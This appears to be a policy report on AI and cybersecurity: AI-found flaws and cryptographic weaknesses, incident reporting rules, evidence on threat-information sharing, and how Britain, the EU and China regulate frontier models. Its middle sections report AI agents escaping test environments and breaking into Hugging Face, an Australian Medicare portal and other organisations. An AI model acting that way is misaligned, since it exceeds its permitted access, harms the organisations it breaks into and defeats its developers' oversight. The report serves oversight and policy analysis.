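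Maintainers can produce more patches with help. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches as well as to find flaws, but maintainers still have to review those patches. Money for reviewers would help, but Anthropic's first commitments allowed up to 25 times as much for running its model as for donations to open-source organisations. Anthropic has since partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort and process reports.

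Better public records will not solve the problem either. CISA is trying to make entries in the CVE register more accurate and complete, but Cian Heasley of the security company Acumen Cyber pointed out in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that a cleaner register "doesn't make anyone's patching backlog smaller". The invented figures also leave out the slow work of installing each patch.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

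On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves that a website or software update is genuine. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they affect even programs without mistakes. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

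They told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish and when. They did not name the algorithms, explain their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. The usual 90-day procedure would not work here, because no single maintainer can repair a mathematical weakness. The remedy is to replace the standard in every product that uses it.

A replacement already exists in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist the quantum computers that could one day break much of today's encryption. NIST's post-quantum standards use different mathematics, and the two companies said that the weaknesses do not affect them. Officials can therefore tell operators what to do without revealing which algorithms are weak. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA urged those who run the government's most sensitive systems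 to speed up their move to the new methods ahead of a 1 January deadline. The NSA also told them to list everything that relies on the old methods.

Secrecy made the warning harder to interpret. For three days, the public did not know that the government's announcement referred to the companies' discoveries. Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks thought the government was responding to a rumour that AI had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Operators who do not know which algorithm is weak cannot tell which systems to replace first. But naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look years before most operators could replace it.

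The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found may not stay secret. If the companies found the same weaknesses independently, which their statement leaves unclear, a third laboratory could probably find them too. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have restricted access to their findings because anyone who stole them would have the attack without doing the research.

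Replacing cryptography takes much longer than installing an ordinary patch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Britain's NCSC has advised large organisations to finish by 2035. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that some devices have cryptography built into their hardware, which may be impossible to update. Replacing cryptography also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied in the hope of decrypting them later.

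The new standards could also have weaknesses. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a separate theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It would need a quantum computer and, at the key sizes in use, would be much slower than existing attacks. Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest available, but its long-term confidence in that kind of mathematics has fallen, according to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*.

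The NSA therefore wants new systems to have "cryptographic agility", meaning enough memory and processing power to switch algorithms again. A large bank can write that requirement into its contracts, but a small water utility whose pump controllers cannot change algorithms has to wait for the manufacturer or buy new controllers.

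## What do AI developers have to report when their own systems cause a breach?

In 2026, no federal law specifically required an American AI developer to tell anyone that its agent had broken into someone else's computers. California required AI developers to report only the most serious incidents. Developers mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. In one case, it took 83 days for Australia's government to hear about a break-in at one of its agencies.

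### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour behind its agents' attack on Hugging Face back to May. OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment (the agents did not act as their makers intended) as much as a failure of security. Hugging Face dates the attack from 9 to 13 July and counted 17,600 actions by the AI, most of which achieved nothing, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later reported that the main attack began on 8 July.

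Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had reported an autonomous AI agent to law enforcement without knowing whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was one of the victims, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July, OpenAI staff linked a break-out in their own systems to a cyber test and began cancelling the login details involved. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some as well, learned that it already had, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

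OpenAI announced this on 21 July, but the details came out slowly. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller account and that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. By 30 July, OpenAI had added that the agent also used publicly exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 49 days after the main attack began.

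OpenAI also searched its records of what it called "billions" of earlier agent runs and found a break-in in Australia that nobody had noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

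OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, until 10 September. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox for security tips, where agency staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it publicly on 24 September, Australian time.

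| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 8 July, by OpenAI's account | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agent was responsible | 20 July (12 days later) | By 12 August (54 days) |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July (12 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| The public learned who was responsible | 21 July (13 days) | 24 September (97 days) |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay in telling Australia at 84 days, apparently counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

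In the Hugging Face case, almost all the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened, and OpenAI went public a day after that. In the Medicare case, it took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. A legal deadline could have shortened only the reporting delay. Finding a break-in sooner takes better monitoring by both the victim and the developer. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Albanese ordered investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

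### Other developers' cases

Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations that summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Meta's case, in which a model broke into an outside company during a security test, was public by early August. In September, OpenAI revealed six more cases of agents misbehaving. In October, officials were dealing with an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

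CNA reported that companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Many of the developers' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer. If so, the published cases are a small sample that the companies largely chose themselves, and the average delay across all incidents is unknown.

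### What American law required

Existing federal rules on reporting cyberattacks were written for victims. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, requires CISA to make critical infrastructure operators report serious attacks within 72 hours, but the duty falls on the operator under attack and starts only once CISA's final rule is in force. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it important to investors. That rule covers the company's own systems and data, so it may not apply when the company's AI agent breaks into someone else's. Every state also has a law on leaks of personal data, but OpenAI found no sign of such a leak from the Medicare website.

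California comes closest to covering the developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. A large developer that fails to report risks a fine of up to $1 million. The law covers four kinds of incident:

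- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law reserves this term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

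Nobody was hurt in either OpenAI case, and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. The Hugging Face agents did get past OpenAI's controls, and their test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that escaping is not deception. The Medicare agent, which broke into a website to look up statistics, fits the definition even less well. California's public records law does not cover these reports, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one. The reporting law also doesn't require a developer to notify an organisation its model has attacked.

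New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for a similar range of incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for any of the 2026 cases. The European Union and China already have their own deadlines.

If an AI agent breaks into a company, reads its files and leaves without hurting anyone, the agent's developer may have no duty under American law to report the breach.

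### The task force's plan for early warnings

The White House's Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026. This started its 120-day term, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so the term ends on 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

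The task force plans to set up protocols for developers to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to a White House account quoted by NDTV. Michael is in charge of building the reporting system. The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but did not name a deadline or a penalty. They did not discuss new laws at the first meeting, though the charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require developers to notify the government.

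Members met again on 12 November and discussed standards for developers and how to encourage operators to report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. An operator is often the first to notice an intrusion, as Hugging Face was, but may not report it if the report could be used in a lawsuit over poor security.

If Michael's reporting system sent developers' warnings directly to the Pentagon, his own department, the 2015 sharing law might not protect the developers from lawsuits over sharing them. The victim could still sue over the break-in itself, whichever channel the developers used.

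Developers also have to consider who else will read their warnings. The task force is setting up a law enforcement and consumer protection committee that includes the Justice Department and the FTC. The Justice Department also has its own AI task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's group and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Unless officials limit how prosecutors can use an early warning, a developer's lawyers will probably want to keep it short.

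Democrats in Congress had broader doubts. Representative Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or was a public relations exercise.

### Where is CISA?

CISA normally takes companies' reports of cyberattacks, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes the agency as "nowhere to be seen" when Trump announced the task force. It had already been sidelined that spring, when the White House was working out how to respond to Claude Mythos Preview. An industry source told Axios that staff cuts and doubts about the agency's future had made it harder for companies to know with whom to share threat intelligence (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). A second reporting system could add to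 that confusion unless officials explain where to send each type of report.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in June that the agency was ready for a leading role in the White House's AI security work, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The task force is also supposed to coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. In October, CISA, the NSA and CAISSI also published voluntary guidance on isolating models during tests. They advised developers to use outside monitoring tools, decide in advance when to shut down a test, and not rely only on other AI systems to watch the model.

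The White House is also trying to rebuild CISA, which has added more than 200 people and expects over 400 more within months, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. That would meet the Secretary of Homeland Security's June estimate that the agency probably needed about 600 hires, but it would not replace all of the roughly 1,000 people who left in the first months of Trump's second term. New staff also need time to get to know the operators they are meant to help. These staffing figures don't explain why CISA has no visible role in the task force. If the reason is a shortage of people, the case for leaving it out will weaken as the new staff arrive.

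### A board to investigate the worst cases

Developers largely investigate their own incidents. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face review itself, with outside advisers and oversight from its safety and security committee. Two bills in Congress would create an independent board to investigate such incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes to find their causes without deciding who should pay.

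Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on 18 November, during a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The bill would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to establish the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent more. According to ExecutiveGov, the board could not regulate anyone, and its findings could not make anyone liable. It would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, and each investigation would need the votes of a majority of its members. The bill would also set rules on conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

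Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, had proposed a similar board in September. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the board's five members would need Senate confirmation and that no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would also study near misses, in which an agent almost carried out an attack. It would cover only attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so attacks on a platform like Hugging Face might be excluded. Markey argued that the public was learning important details "piecemeal" from companies with little reason to disclose their failures.

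Subpoenas matter because most of the evidence about why an agent acted as it did is on the developer's servers. Hugging Face could count the intruder's actions from its own records but not see that the behaviour had begun in May. An earlier American body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

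Prompt reporting would still be necessary with a board, because the board's inquiries could take months, while other possible victims need a warning within days, and it can only investigate incidents it has heard of. Placing the board inside CISA would give it technical colleagues but could make it awkward for the board to criticise CISA's handling of a case. Both bills lapse in January unless Congress passes them before then.

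### Compulsory or voluntary reports?

A compulsory rule would have sped up the Medicare notice if it had covered the incident and OpenAI had obeyed it. A 72-hour deadline, counted from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day deadline would have given it until 27 August. Under either deadline, Australia would still have learned of the break-in roughly eight to ten weeks after it happened.

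Reporting deadlines don't always work, as Services Australia's own record shows. Australian law requires organisations to report serious leaks of personal data to a regulator. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency reported 117 of 165 such leaks at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. That is longer than OpenAI's 29 days. The audit suggests that a reporting duty needs enforcement, and perhaps simpler forms, before it changes what an organisation does.

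Supporters of voluntary reporting can also cite the Medicare case. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, so OpenAI could have kept quiet. Instead it described the flaw, offered to brief the agency's security team, and exposed itself to a government inquiry into whether it had broken the law. A harsh response might discourage the next developer from searching its old records so thoroughly. Legal protection would reduce that risk, but if it also covered the break-in, developers would have less reason to prevent one. A narrower rule could bar prosecutors and plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them build a case from the victim's own records.

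Neither compulsory nor voluntary reporting reveals incidents that a developer fails to notice. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because the records are too long for people to read. METR and similar groups can examine some incidents, but only on the developers' terms. A compulsory rule could at least allow a regulator to demand the records and punish a company for hiding something. If reporting is voluntary, outsiders depend on leaks, independent researchers and victims who keep good logs.

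The two approaches can be combined. The first notice could be compulsory and short, giving the victim's name, the date, the flaw and someone to call. The full technical account could follow with legal protection, since it takes time to write and contains most of the details that would worry a lawyer. Developers would still object that a short deadline produces false alarms, and an agency that receives many of them needs enough staff to sort them.

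The notice would also have to reach the people who can fix the problem. The task force's protocols are meant to alert the American government, and reports under California's law go to a state office, but the people who had to close the hole in the Medicare website were in Australia. The 2015 sharing law doesn't protect a developer that warns a foreign government, so a company could follow all the American procedures and still leave a foreign victim waiting for the American government to pass on the warning.

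## What evidence is there that sharing threat information reduces harm?

There is good evidence that a detailed warning gets people to fix a problem sooner, but very little evidence on whether sharing threat information reduces the number of successful attacks. Most official figures are counts of the warnings an agency sent, so they don't measure either effect.

Researchers can measure four different things: how much information organisations share, how fast it arrives, whether anyone acts on it, and whether fewer attacks succeed. Within an hour of learning that criminals are using a server, CISA might send the server's address to 1,000 water utilities. That would score very well on volume and speed, but if only 50 utilities blocked the address and the criminals moved to another server the next day, hardly anyone would be safer.

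### Counting indicators

The best-documented case is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA set up in 2016 under the 2015 sharing law. Participants' computers use it to exchange signs of attacks and ways to block them. The table uses figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

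| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Single participants caused the large swings in the number of indicators shared. The number fell sharply in 2022 after one federal contributor, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the one for federal agencies. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the yearly total probably counts the same indicators twice. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

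The quality of the information has been a problem for longer. DHS OIG (2020) found that AIS had more participants and shared more information, but had made limited progress on quality. According to Defense One (2022), the inspector general later reported that most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. CISA has since added a score that helps users decide which indicators to trust. In the 2025 audit, CISA officials said that users were less concerned about the volume of information than about the difficulty of finding what was relevant to their own sector.

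AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. When the auditors asked 135 participants whether it worked, only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. They found it useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. In 2023, CISA also shared 2,315 classified indicators with a few infrastructure operators. It then stopped because it decided that the cost in technology and staff was greater than "any assumed successes warranted".

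The IT-ISAC, the technology companies' sharing body, objects to judging AIS by its number of participants. Its *A Decade of CISA 2015* (2025) points out that thousands of companies receive the indicators through an ISAC or a security supplier without joining AIS themselves. Participant numbers therefore understate AIS's reach. The IT-ISAC also argues that sharing should be judged by whether recipients reduce their risk, and gives an example. One member discovered an exploit for an unpatched flaw and shared the details, so other members could protect themselves two weeks before the software's maker released a fix. The example shows that sharing can help, but the IT-ISAC chose it and does not say how many members acted.

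### Speed and action

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) drew on interviews with 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies, including two ISACs. The most common complaints, with 13 mentions each, were a lack of money and staff, and limits on sharing classified or sensitive material. Ten of the 21 organisations named slow sharing as an obstacle, and nine said they could not act on the information. One outside body said the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after it was identified.

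GAO recommended that the National Cyber Director's office start measuring the results of its sharing initiatives. The office agreed that such measures were missing but disagreed with the recommendation, which GAO still lists as open. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (July 2025) concluded that the 2015 law had "positively contributed" to sharing. Its evidence covered procedures, tools and the number of indicators, but it did not estimate how many attacks were prevented.

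CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws shows more clearly whether people act on warnings. It is free and public, yet organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of its flaws in Verizon's latest study, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, so AI does not explain the drop. The catalogue may still help, since organisations might have fixed even fewer flaws without it, but many clearly need more than a warning.

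CISA also warns individual organisations when it learns that a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock files and demand payment, may be about to begin. Edwards (2024) reports in *CISA Helps Critical Infrastructure Organizations Prevent Ransomware Attacks Through Pilot Program* that CISA sent 1,754 of these warnings to infrastructure operators in 2023. By August 2025 the total had passed 4,300. DeGrazia, in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, gives an estimate of $9 billion for the damage the warnings had potentially prevented.

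That is about $2.1 million per warning, a plausible cost for a serious attack. But the total depends on how many of the attacks would have succeeded without the warning, which nobody can observe. Dave Stern, who led the work, resigned in December 2025 after the government tried to move him to its disaster relief agency, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Experiments with warnings

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that sent warnings to some people and not others. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) used two months of reports about websites that were spreading malicious software. They sent detailed notices about some sites, brief notices about others, and none about the rest. Within a day, 32 percent of the sites in the detailed group were clean, against 13 percent of those that got no notice. After 16 days the figures were 62 and 45 percent. Brief notices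 had about the same effect as no notice, and a second notice from another sender added nothing. This suggests that the missing context in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) was a serious defect.

A later randomised experiment, *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, tested whether it matters who sends the warning by comparing notices from an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed notices again increased cleanup, but the sender's reputation made no clear difference. Hennig, Veit and colleagues report in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* that other studies have had differing results on senders and wording.

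The benefits of sharing may not last. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016), in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, followed more than 28,000 malicious web addresses that a non-profit group had shared with 41 organisations over five years. The reported pages were cleaned up, and attackers were less likely to take them over again. But after receiving a batch of reports, some providers cleaned up later infections faster while others became slower.

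All these studies concern infected websites. A site owner can often delete a malicious file in minutes, whereas a power company may have to wait months for a planned shutdown before it can change its equipment.

#### A volunteer coalition

Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, studied sharing on a larger scale. In March 2020, security specialists founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to fight criminals who were exploiting the pandemic. It attracted more than 4,000 members and published a free list of malicious web domains. The researchers noted when each domain appeared on the list and checked whether domain registration companies had already acted against it or Google's browser warnings already covered it.

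The list added little for 58 percent of the domains because someone else had already acted against them. For domains related to COVID-19, the figure was only 25 percent. Sharing was most useful against a new kind of threat that existing defences were not set up to detect. But the coalition accepted most domains only if at least ten scanners had already flagged them, which kept false alarms low but also excluded many of the new domains. Only about 5 percent of the domains that members submitted through its main sharing platform reached the list.

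A founder of the coalition wrote in Sophos' *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) that one internet service using the list had blocked more than 10 million attempts to load malicious content. This figure is closer to an outcome than a count of indicators is, but it doesn't show how many crimes were prevented. One person may have clicked the same link several times, and browser warnings might have stopped some of the other attempts even without the list.

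### Why cause is hard to show

Comparing break-ins at companies that do and don't belong to an ISAC is an unreliable way to measure whether sharing reduces harm. Companies that join tend to have more money and a security team to read the warnings, so they would probably suffer fewer successful attacks anyway. But large banks attract more attackers than small shops, which biases the comparison the other way. Members may also discover more break-ins because they know what to look for, which would make them appear less safe than companies that never noticed theirs. Non-members benefit too when a software maker fixes a flaw that an ISAC member reported, and the comparison would miss that benefit.

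Successful prevention also leaves little trace. If a hospital blocks a criminal's server before anyone contacts it, the hospital's records show no attack. Nobody knows whether the criminal would have tried to get in, or succeeded.

Statistical methods can deal with some of this. Wattal's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* describes a study of more than 3,000 American hospitals from 2010 to 2015. The researchers matched similar hospitals and compared changes in breaches at those that joined a network for exchanging patient records with changes at those that did not. Joining cut the likelihood of a breach by 35 percent. The hospitals were sharing medical records, not threat information, and they also adopted more security software after joining, so the result is weak evidence about ISACs. A similar design could test ISACs if researchers had membership dates and reliable records of break-ins.

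### Why companies share too little

Even if sharing works, each company has reasons to leave it to others. Suppose a hospital spends $5,000 in staff and lawyers' time to write a useful warning about an attack, and the warning saves 20 other hospitals $1,000 each. The other hospitals gain $20,000 in total, but the one that wrote the warning is $5,000 worse off. It would do better to read other hospitals' warnings and write none, which economists call free riding.

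Only 47 of the 738 people with access to the COVID-19 coalition's main platform for submitting indicators contributed any, and ten of those supplied 90 percent. Many sharing groups therefore require members to contribute in return for access. Bouwman and colleagues point out that this requirement turns the information into a "club good", which benefits only members. It also shuts out small operators that have little to offer.

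Companies also worry about their reputation. *A Structured Analysis of Information Security Incidents in the Maritime Sector* (2021) reports interviews in which shipping companies said they kept attacks quiet mainly to avoid economic harm and damage to their image. Two interviewees knew of incidents at other companies that were never made public. Some companies stayed out of sharing groups because they distrusted the other participants.

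Liability also discourages sharing. The 2015 sharing law reduces a company's liability for sharing information, but not for the break-in itself. Competition discourages sharing too, because a security company that gives away what it knows about an attacker may be giving a competitor something to sell. Federal agencies also hold back. CISA officials told the inspector general that some would share only with other agencies, and that others did not want to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders.

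### What AI changes

AI can make warnings cheaper to write and easier to use by summarising attacks, removing names and picking out the warnings that matter to a particular water company. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect AI to help organisations combine threat information automatically and share more of it. If AI cut the cost of the hospital's warning from $5,000 to $500, the hospital would still lose money by sharing it, but a membership rule or a sense of duty might be enough to persuade it to share.

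Reports that are easier to produce could also add to backlogs like GOLD EAGLE's, because repair capacity is not growing, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

AI may also shorten the useful life of some indicators. GAO describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products to find versions the products would miss. If attackers can easily produce new versions, defenders gain less from fingerprints of known files and more from descriptions of how the attack works. Delays like the FBI's five months also do more harm.

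AI probably does least to change companies' worries about reputation. Automated systems can hide a sender's identity, and *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Incentives and Barriers* argues that this encourages companies to share. Hiding the sender would work for one bank among thousands, but an AI developer that reports misuse of its own model is harder to disguise, because there are only a few leading developers and the details may reveal which model the attacker used. AI also does not settle the legal doubts about the 2015 law.

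Existing channels can carry warnings about some AI-assisted attacks. Phishing, for example, uses a fake message to trick someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told CyberScoop it might turn out that "phishing is still phishing" even when AI tools do it, though he said something about it might be fundamentally different. If a bank receives a fake invoice, its ISAC can pass on the sender's address and the link whether a person or a model wrote the text. It is harder to use existing channels to share information that only a developer holds, such as the prompts behind an attack or a test showing what an unreleased model can do.

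### The options GAO lists

In its November 2026 assessment, GAO reported that several experts saw insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI. GAO set out 16 policy options under four goals.

| Goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Better guidance and practice | Harmonise security requirements; improve threat information sharing; close gaps in dealing with AI privacy risks; apply basic security practices better |
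| Research | Study how to adopt AI safely for security; improve identity management for AI agents; expand test environments |
| Control of AI security tools | Keep a rule-based fallback for critical functions; require human approval for consequential actions; buy AI products according to risk; check tools' output; check that tools are worth having; give a senior official charge of privacy risks; restrict autonomous or unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it is certified |
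| Workforce | Maintain current security skills; build AI expertise |

GAO presents these as alternatives, not recommendations. It drew on published research, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts, so the list reflects informed opinion about what might help rather than measured results.

Sharing threat information helps most when recipients act quickly, and software can block a suspicious address as soon as a warning arrives. But warnings are sometimes wrong. Even the COVID-19 coalition, with its strict checks, listed some legitimate websites, whose owners had to ask to be taken off the list. Requiring human approval would catch some of these mistakes but slow the response. A hospital might let its software block an unfamiliar web address automatically but require a person to approve disconnecting the system that holds patients' records.

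## What do Britain, the European Union and China do differently?

Britain publishes detailed test results for frontier models but cannot force a developer to hand over a model. The European Union can demand access and impose fines, but it began enforcing those rules only in August 2026 and has few staff to do so. China makes companies report serious attacks within hours and flaws in their own products within two days. Its compulsory tests of AI services mostly cover the content the services produce, and cover hacking much less.

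### Britain tests by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government with more than 100 technical staff. It is not a regulator, so it cannot delay a release or fine anyone. Its funding is larger and more predictable than that of CAISSI, the American testing centre formerly called CAISI. DSIT, the since-abolished science and technology department that housed AISI, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not specify AISI's share.

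Developers let AISI test models before release under voluntary agreements, but in September 2026 that access turned out to depend on the US government as well. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI had already said in a letter that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

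The Trump administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

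Some British officials and politicians want firmer powers. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would give AISI legal powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, suggested that developers must allow independent testing. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, replied the next day that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it imposed a legal duty, because companies in the United States and China build them. In Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he said that having rules but "no one to regulate" was as bad as having all the developers and no rules.

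Reynolds is right that Britain has little leverage over foreign developers. But AISI lost access in September even though Britain had no such law, because of a request from another government. A legal duty might have given the companies a reason to refuse that request. It might also have led them to sell their newest models elsewhere first, which would have hurt British defenders who wanted to use them.

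### The EU can compel, but has just begun

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's repealed order. Under Article 55, developers have to test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any risks they find. Developers also have to protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

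Testing is therefore compulsory, but the developer does most of it. Nobody in Brussels has to approve a model before its release.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Under the code, every developer of such a model has to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "cyber offence". The last covers models that make sophisticated cyberattacks much easier or more damaging, for instance by automatically finding flaws and writing exploits. The developer has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, then test the model against that limit, usually with help from outside evaluators. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

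Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another way. The code lets developers set their own thresholds, so the difficulty of comparing them that the Frontier Model Forum described exists in Europe too.

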